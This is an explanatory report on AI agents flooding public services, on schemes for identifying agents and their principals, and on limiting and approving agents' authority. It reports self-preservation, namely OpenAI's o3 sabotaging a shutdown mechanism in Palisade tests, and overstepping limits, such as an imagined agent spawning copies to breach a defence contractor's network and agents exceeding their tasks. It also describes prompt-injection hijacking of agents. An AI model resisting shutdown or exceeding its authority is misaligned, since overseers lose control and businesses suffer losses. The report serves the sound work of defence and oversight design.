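A few very long cases can overload an office. One American superintendent told Prothero's newspaper that complaints which once took 15 minutes could now take three to four hours of staff time. If one complaint in ten took that long, the average would rise from 15 minutes to about 35, and the office would need more than twice the staff for the same number of complaints. An office that counts only incoming cases would miss this, so it should also record how long they take.

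### Two services in the risk matrix

Schmitz and colleagues offer a risk matrix for deciding which services to worry about. Five of its 13 factors concern the likelihood of flooding and eight concern its severity. They based the matrix on their cases, theory and earlier surges in demand. Nobody has yet tested whether it predicts anything, so it is best to treat it as a checklist.

The table applies the main factors to a civil claim for money and to a tax return that each person may file only once a year. The answers are rough, and an office would replace them with its own figures.

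| Question | Civil money claim | Annual tax return |
|---|---|---|
| Can cheap, widely available AI do the work? | Yes, a chatbot can draft the claim | Partly, since it also needs the person's financial records |
| Does the interface suit an agent? | Yes, the claimant can explain the dispute in words online | Less so, if the form is mostly figures behind a secure login |
| Has effort held demand down? | Yes, through the cost of a lawyer | Yes where filing is voluntary |
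| Does a rule limit the number? | Not one per person | Yes, one a year |
| What can the user gain? | The sum in dispute | A refund |
| Can the office absorb a surge? | Poorly, if a judge must hear the case | Fairly well, if software can check most returns |
| What follows a successful request? | More court time, and costs for the defendant | A payment from public funds |

Civil claims look worse on nearly every criterion. A court must process a valid claim, and the defendant must respond to it. TechRadar reports that businesses are spending significant sums on cases brought by former employees who use AI, and courts' budgets don't include that spending.

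JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* reports that County Court claims rose 30%, from 319,242 in the last quarter of 2022 to 415,807 in the last quarter of 2025. But claims were relatively low in 2022, and the total includes debt claims by companies, which already had lawyers before ChatGPT was released.

Schmitz and colleagues name tax returns among the services at highest near-term risk, because they are complicated and can pay well, but also say that the limit of one a year restricts how much demand agents can add. How much it restricts demand depends on how many eligible people already file. If 80% do, the number of returns can grow by at most a quarter, but if filing is voluntary and only half do, it can double. The limit also doesn't restrict what each return contains. An agent that finds every deduction makes returns slower to check and refunds larger, and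 a taxpayer who dislikes the result can have the agent write an objection. Dutch objections to the property valuations used for tax are among the more serious cases in the dataset.

A service doesn't have to score high on every factor to be flagged in a first pass. Schmitz and colleagues found that their more serious cases had two things in common: each successful request was worth a lot to the sender or forced the office to do a lot of work, and friction rather than design had protected the service. An office can check for both today without forecasting AI progress. It should then compare the number of people who could apply with the number who do and the number it could handle.

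### Who is making the new requests

A surge can also mean that a service has started to reach the people it exists for. TNO points out that governments plan services around an expected level of use, and that many people never claim what they are owed because they can't manage the procedure or don't know they qualify. Loosemore expects much of the new demand to be legitimate. Local Government Lawyer, a trade publication, notes that having to complain in writing has kept out people with real grievances who struggle to put them into words. On this view, the old workload was low partly because the service was failing people, and the overload is the first accurate measure of need.

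Some offices already act on this view. Ombudsman Western Australia tells agencies that it doesn't matter whether someone used AI if the problem is clear. If the problem is unclear, the Ombudsman tells agencies to ask the person to explain it in their own words.

More access need not mean proportionately more work. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) gives the example of its website WhatDoTheyKnow, which publishes freedom of information requests and the answers, so one person's request can save the next person from sending one. The charity suggests treating complaints and MPs' casework similarly, by looking for the common cause behind many individual cases. Complaints from fifty tenants about mould in the same block could then lead to one repair programme. This works less well for benefit appeals, because the office still has to decide each person's case.

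Nobody has measured how much of the new demand is justified, but success rates give some indication. If the number of appeals doubles and the same share succeed, twice as many people get a wrong decision corrected. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI had improved claimants' chances in the German social courts, but many more claimants could still be getting wrong decisions corrected there.

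The Welsh figures are less encouraging. The ombudsman intervened in 18% of the complaints about public services that the office closed, down from 20% the year before. If closures rose by 10% along with complaints, the number of interventions hardly changed, and the extra complaints mostly just added work. But the office says that AI tools misinform people about its powers and that some people complain to it before they have complained to the public body itself. Those people may have good cases that they sent to the wrong place.

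Clearing a backlog of valid claims also means paying them. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past, so even if an office hired enough staff to handle every new application, the budget could still be too small to pay the valid ones.

### What governments can do about it

Schmitz and colleagues sort the possible responses into two groups. A government can suppress demand by adding friction such as fees and caps or by making a successful request worth less. Or it can increase capacity by hiring staff, redesigning the service around structured forms and digital identity, or using AI to process requests.

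Adding friction is the quickest response. Japanese authorities blocked submissions to a public consultation from certain internet addresses. But friction tends to deter people who are poor or bad with computers more than it deters a determined campaigner with an agent. Cutting benefits works however capable agents become, but it usually needs legislation and hurts everyone who relies on them. Redesigning a service can take years. AI can speed up processing sooner, although many countries restrict automated decisions.

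Governments had responded explicitly in 56% of the 84 cases, mostly with small or non-binding measures such as guidance on using AI. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, added friction in 14 and redesigned something in 13, always on a small scale. Schmitz and colleagues did not measure whether any of this worked. They base their confidence that governments can cope mainly on earlier surges, such as mass comment campaigns. They expect friction to become the default because it is the only response available once a surge has begun.

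To avoid that, they recommend that governments audit their services now, plan digital identity for the most exposed ones, and check which responses are legal before they need them. The legal check takes little work and is easy to neglect. UK authorities can already refuse information requests that are vexatious or would cost too much to answer. But Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* points out that Parliament did not write those rules with machine-generated requests in mind. Under the ICO's guidance on vexatious requests, authorities consider a request's burden, motive and value, so one that refuses a request merely because a chatbot wrote it would have a weak case.

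## Establishing which agent is acting and who answers for it

A limit of one tax return a year works only if the tax office can tell when two returns come from the same person. A timber merchant who sells on credit has to know whom to bill. When agents file the returns and place the orders, the tax office and the merchant both need a way to connect an agent with whoever is responsible for it. The designers of such an identity system have to decide what each identity belongs to, who issues it and who may look it up.

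### What to identify

The agent that pays the building firm's invoices runs on a model that an AI developer trained. A software company, the operator, configured and hosts the agent. Three copies may be running this morning, all for the building firm, which is their principal. An identity could belong to the model, its developer, the agent as configured, the operator, a single running copy, or the principal.

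| Identity belongs to | What a supplier learns | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model | How such agents tend to behave | Which of perhaps millions of agents this is |
| The running copy | Which process sent the order | Who pays if the copy has since shut down |
| The operator | Which company can stop the agent | Which of its customers the agent works for |
| The principal | Who should pay | Which of the principal's agents made the mistake |

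An unpaid merchant mainly needs to identify the agent's principal. An engineer trying to stop a faulty agent needs to identify the running copy, and a regulator investigating the same fault at many firms needs to identify the model.

Some proposals therefore combine them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to the signature of its current code and model, and having systems check that identity at every critical operation. An altered agent would fail the next check, but so would an agent that had just received a routine update, unless someone reissued its identity first.

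A match is still little evidence of whose instructions the agent is following. Otsuka and colleagues describe how an attacker can take over an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. The agent then works for the attacker, even though its model is the same and its credential is still valid.

A company can issue identities to its own agents, as it issues passes to its staff. Strangers have less reason to trust those identities, so dealings between strangers tend to need identities issued by an independent registry or a government. This is the idea behind Estonia's identity codes for agents.

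### Why agents are hard to count

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI agent speed up their home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to test nearby networks. The FBI arrives three months later because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that authorised the connection.

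It isn't clear how many agents took part. The original and its 17 copies could count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as 18, because each had its own task and memory. The agents from other companies might count separately or as part of the same team.

Identifying an agent gets harder over time, because a long-running agent can receive a new model, new instructions and new memories until nothing of the original is left. Other agents last only for a single task. Inspecting an agent doesn't settle which one it is, since nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from its internal workings. Hadfield and colleagues, who add that agents can merge, want an ID system that records which agents came from which and works for an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds as well as for one that lasts 20 years.

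The number of agents matters whenever a rule applies to each agent. If a website allows every agent 100 requests an hour, an agent that starts 17 copies of itself can make 1,800. If the limit applies to each principal instead, all 18 agents share the same 100 requests. Arbel and colleagues call the link from an agent's action to a human principal "thin" identity. That link is enough to enforce a limit per principal and to send a bill.

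They think the law will also need "thick" identity, which distinguishes agents by their goals so that courts can penalise an agent itself. A firm cannot watch everything its clerk does, so the law punishes a clerk who steals, and sometimes the firm too. An agent that stood to lose money or computing power might avoid harm that its principal could not foresee. But the penalty has to reach the right agent. A guilty twin whose sister always takes the blame has no reason to stop, unless she cares what happens to her sister.

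There is a little evidence on whether copies of a model care about each other, as twins might. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said that no other copy existed and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend their self-interest to their copies. But that wording also made the shutdown sound more drastic, which might explain the result just as well.

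Most institutions can manage without thick identity for now. The timber merchant wants its money, and the building firm has some.

### A legal entity with its own keys

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid counting agents altogether by creating a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. People own it and AI systems run it. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued. It would work roughly like this:

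1. A person registers the A-corp, puts the ownership on public record and receives a unique number for it.
2. A managing agent receives the A-corp's private key. This is a secret number that lets its holder sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with a matching public key.
3. The manager gives other agents limited tokens. One copy might be able to look at network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100.
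4. A bank or shop that deals with one of these agents checks the signature and the token's limits.
5. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the token back to the private key, the A-corp and its owner.

The bank does not need to know whether it dealt with one agent or 18. The A-corp cannot deny responsibility for what an agent did with its key, because the law treats the A-corp as the only actor. This is stricter than the rule for ordinary companies, which can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the scope of their job.

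Thick identity is supposed to follow from self-interest. An A-corp owns the money and computing power that its agents need, and loses some of it whenever a court awards damages against it. Its managing agent therefore has reason to share the key only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that share it carelessly will run out of money and disappear. Arbel and colleagues support this mainly by comparing A-corps with ordinary companies, and also with an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. The comparison offers limited reassurance, because badly run companies can do a lot of damage before they fail.

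Limited liability is a bigger problem. Suppose an A-corp with £5,000 in its account sends out £800,000 in mistaken payments. Its owner could normally lose no more than the £5,000, though courts can make owners pay more if they used the company for fraud or left it with too little money. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability at first, partly because it gives people a reason to register, but would consider unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. Hadfield and colleagues warn that people could use such entities to shift liability onto an agent. They also report that Argentina's Congress is considering a bill for such companies, and that Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026.

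The building firm would gain little from an A-corp, because it is already a company that the merchant can sue. But it could use the A-corp's arrangement of keys and tokens today, since that part needs no new law. Arbel and colleagues point out that workplace software already works this way. If someone steals a laptop, the IT department cancels that laptop's token and everyone else keeps working.

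### Certificates inside an organisation

Large organisations had to identify software long before they had AI agents. They run thousands of programs that need to talk to one another, and typing in a password each time is impractical. A common solution is SPIFFE, a standard for giving each running program (a "workload") its own certificate. Otsuka and colleagues consider it the most mature option for authenticating agents. At the building firm, it would work as follows:

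1. An administrator records what the genuine invoice agent looks like, including the account it runs under and a digital fingerprint of its software.
2. When a copy of the agent starts, it requests an identity from a small program on the same machine.
3. That program inspects the copy and compares it with the administrator's record. Another program on the machine cannot simply ask for the invoice agent's identity, because its fingerprint would not match.
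4. If everything matches, the copy receives a short-lived certificate that names it as the invoice agent.
5. The agent and the payment system show each other their certificates and open an encrypted connection.

Nobody has to give the agent a password or an API key. This matters because people often leave API keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where others can find them, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

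The certificate covers only one connection. If the agent's request passes through a gateway on its way to the payment system, the payment system receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. A draft standard deals with this by having the agent sign the request itself, including its destination, the time and a number used only once. A thief who copies the signed request can't use it to make a new one.

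The payments company Block runs this combination in production, according to a conference talk that Otsuka and colleagues cite. This is good evidence that a large company can operate it, but not of how much harm it prevents. The draft standard was unfinished in April 2026, and its section on security considerations contained only a placeholder.

### Signed requests between organisations

A timber merchant has no reason to trust a certificate that a building firm issued to itself. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, is working on a scheme called Web Bot Auth for agents that visit other organisations' websites. *Agent Identity*, shuji-bonji's guide to the main identity models, groups it with schemes for identities that an agent can carry across the open web.

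The scheme uses the same kind of keys as an A-corp. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a known address on its own website and keeps the private key secret. Each time the agent contacts another website, it signs the request, and the signature covers the site's name and the period for which the signature is valid. The request also includes the public key's address. The receiving website fetches the key, checks the signature and decides how to treat the operator's agents.

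Checking a signature is much better than guessing from the network connection, which fails for agents such as Meta's Muse. A signature is also hard to fake, unlike a browser's name. But the website learns only that the request came from someone with the operator's key, and a fraudster can set up a new website and publish a key there too. Even a well-known operator may host agents for thousands of customers, so the merchant still doesn't know which of them ordered the oak.

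A signed description of the agent has a similar weakness. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets an agent publish an "agent card" that gives its name, its skills and how to authenticate to it, but Otsuka and colleagues note that the operator writes the card and no third party confirms it. The merchant needs an independent party to check that the building firm exists and that the agent works for it.

### Ordering £20,000 of oak through a registry

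Hadfield and colleagues describe a registry that would establish which agent is acting and who answers for it. The proposal came out of a workshop on 8 and 9 August 2026, where 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies, regulators and industry worked on infrastructure for agents.

The principal registers its agent with a third party and receives a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". "Pseudonymous" means that the identifier doesn't reveal the principal's name, though the registry can connect the two. "Pairwise", in identity systems generally, means that the agent uses a different identifier with each organisation. Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a number plate, but a car shows everyone the same plate. With pairwise identifiers, two suppliers can't compare their records to find out that they share a customer.

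The registry also holds an "agent profile" with four kinds of information:

- a "bill of materials", covering the models the agent uses, the tests they have been through and who provides the agent
- the principal's identity
- what the agent may do, and who approved it
- other details that suit the industry, such as what the agent is trying to achieve

To order the oak, the building firm registers its purchasing agent, proves that it is a real company and records that a director has approved timber orders of up to £25,000. The registry then issues an identifier, such as T-7731, for dealings with this merchant.

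The agent then sends the merchant an order for £20,000 of oak on credit, along with the identifier T-7731. Anyone could copy an identifier from an old order, so the agent also needs to sign the new order with a key that the registry has on file.

Under the workshop's design, the merchant can now choose to ignore identity, confirm only that the identifier exists, or ask for particular parts of the profile. If one agent order in 2,000 is false, a £20,000 order on credit carries an expected loss of £10, so a 20p query that would expose a false order is worthwhile. For a £40 box of screws, the expected loss is 2p, and the merchant might not bother. For the oak order, the merchant asks what the agent may order and who the principal is. The firm has agreed to release both, so the merchant sees the £25,000 limit and the firm's name, and sends the oak.

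Suppose instead that the firm is preparing a competitive bid and wants to stay anonymous. The merchant confirms that the identifier exists, accepts the £25,000 limit and ships without learning the firm's name. If nobody pays, the merchant has to go through a legal process to get the name, because a neutral third party holds the sensitive records in escrow and releases them only if the law requires it after an agent has caused harm. The merchant then learns who the firm is and sues it for the £20,000.

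This works for a large debt. For a £400 order, getting the name could easily cost more than the debt, so a sensible merchant would demand the name before shipping on credit, or ask for payment in advance. If most merchants did that, the pseudonyms would protect few ordinary customers. A cheap disclosure procedure for small debts would help, but it would be easier to abuse.

### Who watches the registry

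Pairwise identifiers hide customers from suppliers, but they also hide repeated misconduct. An agent that cheats 50 merchants shows each a different identifier, so only the registry can see that all 50 complaints concern the same agent. The registry therefore has to collect complaints and suspend offenders, which gives it a detailed view of people's business and the power to interrupt that business.

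Otsuka and colleagues explain why cryptography only partly solves the surveillance problem. A zero-knowledge proof lets an agent prove that it has a valid credential without revealing the credential's contents. But someone can still record who asked for proof and when, and use enough of these records to work out what a whole company's agents are doing. A competitor who obtained the building firm's records could see which suppliers it contacted before a bid. Deleting the records quickly would protect the firm but leave investigators with less evidence. Otsuka and colleagues found no existing framework that both gives investigators useful records and keeps people's activities private.

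Control by a registrar is hard to avoid. Otsuka and colleagues point out that even identity systems described as "decentralised" depend on some organisation to run registries and publish lists of cancelled credentials. They also worry that strict requirements would favour companies with identity departments over small firms and hobbyists whose agents are just as trustworthy. Several competing registries would weaken any one registrar's power, but they might compete by checking less. At a minimum, a firm whose agent loses its registration should be able to appeal to somebody outside the registry, and quickly if its business depends on the agent.

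Some agents never register. Hadfield and colleagues would begin with voluntary adoption, which can work where the other party can withhold something the agent needs. A merchant can refuse credit to an unregistered agent, but a website that publishes free information has less to withhold. Arbel and colleagues expect that governments may eventually have to make A-corps compulsory for capable agents, and suggest enforcing such rules where agents need access to markets or computing power. But strict enforcement can make some agents harder to trace. Otsuka and colleagues warn that when a company blocks unapproved agents, employees who find them useful may move them to places where the company keeps no records.

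Unregistered agents may also force people to prove that they are human. A website that wants to exclude these agents has to distinguish them from people, who have no agent ID either. If 100,000 people visit in a day and each spends ten seconds on a test, they lose a total of nearly 280 hours, and capable agents might pass the test anyway. A better approach is to ask for identification only before consequential actions. Hadfield and colleagues note that people already need ID to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. A website could similarly let everyone read its pages but require an account holder's approval before transferring money.

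### How organisations identify agents now

Most of this is far from current practice, at least according to companies that sell products for it. Otsuka and colleagues report that 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identity. That figure and their figure for shared API keys come from a 2026 survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing APIs and agents. In the same survey, only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into how their agents communicate with one another.

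Otsuka and colleagues also describe a nearly twofold gap between organisations' 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents and the 47.1% of agents that they monitor or secure on average. But the two percentages measure different things. A company could reasonably be confident while leaving half its agents unmonitored if those agents only summarise meetings.

A July 2025 analysis of 27 million non-human identities found that companies have 144 of them for every human identity. The analysis was done by Entro Security, which sells tools for managing non-human identities. It counts machine identities in general, so it shows how much software a company already has to keep track of, but very little about AI agents.

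NIST, which does not sell agent identity products, reported similar findings in an August post based on public comments and discussions with companies. It said that people commonly give their own passwords and other credentials to agents, but gave no percentages.

### NIST's position

NIST advises organisations to treat agents as "first-class entities", each with its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. NIST thinks existing standards such as SPIFFE are a good foundation for doing this inside companies. It is less optimistic about consumers' agents, because a shop has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on credentials that link an agent to its user, but NIST describes this as an early effort. It warns that people will keep sharing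 passwords unless the secure option is also easy.

The post belongs to a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The project began in February with NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which asked the public what information an agent's identity should contain and whether that identity should be permanent or last for a single task. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project did not at first aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources. That would have left out much of the timber merchant's problem.

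NIST's Ryan Galluzzo told a conference that the centre received around 650 responses and decided to look at consumer uses as well, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. He said respondents disagreed over whether to adapt existing standards or start again, and more of them favoured adapting. Otsuka and colleagues want to start again, with identity systems for agents designed from first principles. Block's experience supports NIST's view for agents inside one company. The case for starting again is stronger when one agent passes work to another across several companies, because Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that could trace such a chain back to the original principal.

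In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles for NIST. As summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they require each agent to have an identity distinct from those of the people and systems it works for, and require that others can trace this identity to whoever launched the agent. NIST accepts that today's technology cannot fully meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations in business and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide with worked examples. An organisation that has to choose a system now can use the principles as a checklist, though they do not include instructions.

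### Tracing and deterring harm

A registry would help after somebody notices the harm, when the agent may have shut down and its identifier is the main clue left. It would not help anyone notice the harm sooner, and investigators can sometimes trace agents without one, as they did when they linked the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI.

Victims can also get their money back without anyone identifying the agent. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, told the conference that credit card regulations currently protect against fraudulent online purchases by agents. The timber merchant has no such protection when it sells on credit, so it has more reason to want to know who it is dealing with.

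Identification deters harm only if the principal expects to get caught. If a false order brings in £20,000 and a registry exposes half of all offenders, the total penalty has to exceed £40,000 to make the fraud unprofitable. Arbel and colleagues observe that, for honest principals, liability helps only where the principal could have prevented the harm. The building firm might test its agent more carefully if it knew that suppliers could trace mistakes back to the firm, but traceability would not help it prevent a fault it could not foresee.

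Measuring whether registration deters misconduct will take some care, because honest firms are the most likely to register and their agents would probably cause less trouble anyway. A merchant with several branches could get a better answer by requiring agent IDs at a randomly chosen half of them and comparing unpaid orders between the two groups, including orders from agents that never registered.

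## Giving an agent limited authority

Knowing which agent sent a payment, and for whom, doesn't establish whether the agent had permission to send it. An agent that uses the clerk's login can pay any approved supplier up to £10,000, even if the clerk wanted only one invoice paid. Several software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described similar cases, in which their agents stayed inside the allowed workspace but did more than they were asked to do.

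The usual remedy is to give the agent less authority than the person it works for. In a corporate system, the procedure has seven steps:

1. List every action the agent can take that affects anything outside it.
2. Give the agent its own credential, separate from any employee's.
3. Work out what the user, the agent's policy and the current task all permit, and grant only that.
4. Make the permission expire, after a set time or a set number of uses.
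5. Check each consequential action before it takes effect.
6. Decide which actions also need a person's approval.
7. Plan how to withdraw the permission early.

A firm can easily skip the list because it tends to think of an agent as doing one job. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people as the first task in complying with EU law. Its entry for a finance agent includes reading invoices, comparing them with purchase orders, sending them for approval and triggering payment. The building firm's inventory would also include emails to suppliers. Its existing permissions didn't mention emails, so the agent could send 50 queries in a morning.

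### Lending access through OAuth

OAuth, the standard behind many "connect your account" buttons, lets people lend a program part of their access without revealing their password. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of an online calendar that needs a customer's flight times from an airline. It works roughly like this:

1. The calendar sends the customer to the airline's own login page.
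2. The customer logs in and sees what the calendar is asking for, which is to read flight bookings.
3. If the customer agrees, the airline gives the calendar a token that allows this and nothing else.
4. The calendar presents the token whenever it needs flight times, even if the customer is offline, until the token expires or the customer withdraws it.

The calendar can't cancel a flight, because the token doesn't cover cancellations.

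Agents can use OAuth too. Tobin South also led *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity. According to the paper, the current version of OAuth works well when an agent and its tools belong to one organisation and the user is present, but less well when an agent runs for days or deals with other organisations. Otsuka and colleagues trace the difficulty to OAuth's assumptions that a person is there to consent and that authority passes only once, from one program to one service. An agent that works through invoices overnight and hands some to another agent violates both assumptions. In these cases, companies tend to let the agent reuse the user's token or give it an API key with broad access.

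### Naming both the user and the agent

South calls it impersonation when an agent reuses the clerk's token, and wants to replace this with delegation, where the token names the clerk and the agent separately.

An extension of OAuth called token exchange can do this. The agent sends the clerk's token and its own credential to an authorisation server, which issues tokens. The server checks both and returns a new token with the clerk in the "sub" (subject) field and the agent in the "act" (actor) field. If the bank accepted such tokens, its records could show which payments the agent made.

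South and colleagues propose a fuller arrangement with three tokens. One identifies the user and another describes the agent. The user signs the third, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when. A timber merchant, or anyone else who trusts the identity provider, can check all three.

Token exchange doesn't help when the agent has to use the bank's website through a browser, but the building firm can put its own gateway between the agent and the bank. The gateway keeps the bank login in a secure vault and gives the agent only a reference to it, as Otsuka and colleagues describe. When the agent asks for a payment, the gateway checks the request before making the payment. The bank still sees only the clerk, but the firm's own records show which payments came from the agent.

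### Authority to pay one invoice

Suppose one of the building firm's directors asks the agent to pay the timber merchant's £1,200 invoice. Three limits apply, and the agent has only the authority that all three allow.

| Limit | Largest payment | Permitted payees |
|---|---|---|
| What the director may approve | £50,000 | Anyone |
| What the agent's policy allows | £5,000 | Known suppliers |
| What the task requires | £1,200 | The timber merchant |
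| The agent's authority | £1,200, once | The timber merchant, for this invoice |

The director's limit makes no difference here. If a trainee with a £500 limit had asked instead, the agent could not have paid the invoice, so the trainee could not have used the agent to get around that limit. If the merchant were a new supplier, the policy would prevent any payment from satisfying all three limits, and the director would have to make the payment personally or have the firm approve the merchant first.

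The overlap is harder to find when an agent serves several people at once. South describes a finance chief whose agent answers questions in a shared chat channel. The agent can see everyone's salary because the finance chief can, and it may reveal those salaries to colleagues who aren't allowed to see them. It should use only what everyone in the channel may see, but there is no standard way to work out what that is.

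Limits on an agent's task are usually the hardest to write down. Software can easily enforce a rule about which account an agent may use, but an instruction like "sort out the overdue invoices" doesn't make clear which actions are allowed. South and colleagues suggest that an AI model could turn such an instruction into formal rules for the user to correct and approve. They leave open how reliably a model can do this.

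The firm's accounts system can authorise a routine payment when an unpaid invoice matches an order and a delivery note, so a model doesn't need to write the rules. This check would have prevented the £800,000 of duplicate payments, because the firm had already marked those invoices as paid.

The permission check has to sit outside the agent. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that a model can ignore an instruction such as "always ask before deleting" because it is only text. A gateway that requires approval for deletions will block unapproved ones whatever the model decides. This need not slow the agent down much. In Muruaga's tests on an otherwise idle computer, 99% of permission checks took no more than about a quarter of a millisecond.

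### Passing authority to other agents

The invoice agent might ask one agent to read the delivery note and another to make the payment. Neither needs all of the invoice agent's authority, so each time an agent delegates a task, it should pass on only part of its own authority.

Muruaga gives a rule for this. An agent's scope consists of the resources it may use (R), the actions it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it may not take (X). When an agent with scope 1 passes work to an agent whose role has scope 2, the second agent receives

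(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The symbol ∩ keeps only what both scopes contain, and ∪ keeps everything that either contains. An agent therefore can't have more permissions than the agent that delegated to it, and it inherits all of that agent's prohibitions. The agent that reads the delivery note can't make a payment, even if the invoice agent can.

The list of forbidden combinations covers cases that separate permissions miss. An agent may have good reasons to read payroll records and to email suppliers, but the firm doesn't want it to do both in one session, because the agent might email the records to a supplier.

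If the invoice agent starts three payment agents and gives each a £1,200 limit, together they could spend £3,600, so their payments have to count against one shared total. Muruaga proves that the potential damage never grows along a chain of agents, but the proof requires that each agent inherits the running total of what earlier agents have spent.

Token exchange can record every agent in the chain, but it doesn't determine how much authority each should have. An agent can ask the authorisation server for a narrower token, but the server's owner has to write the rules for narrowing it. South also describes Macaroons and Biscuits, which are tokens that holders can restrict further and pass on without contacting the issuer. This is quicker when many agents hand work to one another, but it makes the tokens harder to cancel.

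### Taking authority back

Suppose the firm discovers at 9.05 that its invoice agent is misbehaving, and cancels its access. Agents further down the chain may still hold working tokens. South describes this problem as largely unsolved. Some standards let systems notify each other that a credential is no longer valid, but only systems that use those standards receive the notice.

Even if a token expires after five minutes, an agent that pays every two seconds can make 150 payments first. South suggests also limiting the number of times a token can be used. If a token allows only one payment, the firm knows the most it can lose on that token, however late the cancellation arrives.

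If an attacker takes over an agent, South recommends removing its identity and access rights from every connected system as well as cancelling its tokens, because a forgotten registration could let it back in. A firm can practise this by cancelling a test agent's access and timing how long each system takes to refuse it.

### Deciding what a person must approve

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. Software first blocks actions the firm has forbidden, then allows those the firm has marked as low-risk, and sends the rest to a person. The building firm might forbid its agent from changing suppliers' bank details, let it read invoices freely, and send unusual payments to the clerk.

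The share of actions that reach a person largely determines the cost. If an agent takes 5,000 actions a day and 1% of them need approval, someone has to check 50. At three minutes each, that takes

5,000 × 0.01 × 3 minutes = 150 minutes, or 2.5 hours.

At 5%, it would take 12.5 hours, too much for one person in a day. Using a standard called CIBA, the agent can have the request sent to an employee's phone and do other work while it waits.

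A worse problem is approval fatigue, where people who receive many requests start approving them without reading. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak human review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it examined about agents and users' files. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request didn't explain clearly what the agent was about to do. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that when people approve every request, they may be acting from habit or fatigue rather than trust in the agent.

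People also miss problems when there are few requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who reviewed each action approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the task, even though each participant saw only seven such actions. If the building firm's rules refer half of the agent's harmful actions to the clerk, and the clerk approves 40% of those, the firm stops only 30% of the harmful actions.

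South would rely more on rules written in advance, such as budgets and lists of approved targets. But in the same experiment, people who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action. Only 16 people in this initial sample wrote rules, so the true difference could be from about 10 to 40 points. A company has an advantage over these participants because a specialist can write its rules once and test them before anyone relies on them.

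Cutting the number of approval requests can also go wrong. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated a policy that asked only about amounts and new payees. Attacks still succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that the policy allowed without asking. The exact figure means little because the simulation relied on an assumption about how quickly people tire, but the result shows that fewer requests help only if the remaining ones cover the dangerous actions.

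*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found one method said to offer both security and few interruptions. Software rates the risk of each action and asks a person only about the risky ones. As of May 2026, the paper found no product using this method.

A firm can test whether its reviewers check what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they change or reject a proposal. If the clerk clears 50 requests in four minutes, or about five seconds each, the clerk is probably not reading them. A firm can also insert some deliberately wrong proposals, use software to stop them from taking effect, and count how many the clerk catches.

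### When an agent with valid permission is misled

The main remaining failure is prompt injection, in which an agent with a valid credential follows instructions that someone planted in the text it reads. An agent can also misread a harmless email or invoice. In both cases, the gateway allows the agent's request because the agent has permission to make it.

Narrow permission limits how much money a misled agent can lose. With the clerk's login, it could make 250 payments of £10,000 in a day, a total of £2.5 million. With authority for one invoice, it can pay only £1,200 to the timber merchant. That payment may still be a mistake, perhaps because the merchant delivered the wrong timber, and the permission check cannot detect that.

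*NOMOS* (2026) found the same pattern in simulated banking tests. It turned written policies into automatic checks on an agent's actions. Without the checks, attacks succeeded about 45% of the time with either of two models. With them, no attack met the test's definition of success, but planted instructions still prompted some payments to payees the user already knew. Those payments are still errors, though a firm has a better chance of recovering money from a known supplier than from a stranger.

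### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Most measurements of permission systems use *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. Researchers count how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes. They need the second count because a system could stop every attack by blocking everything the agent tries to do.

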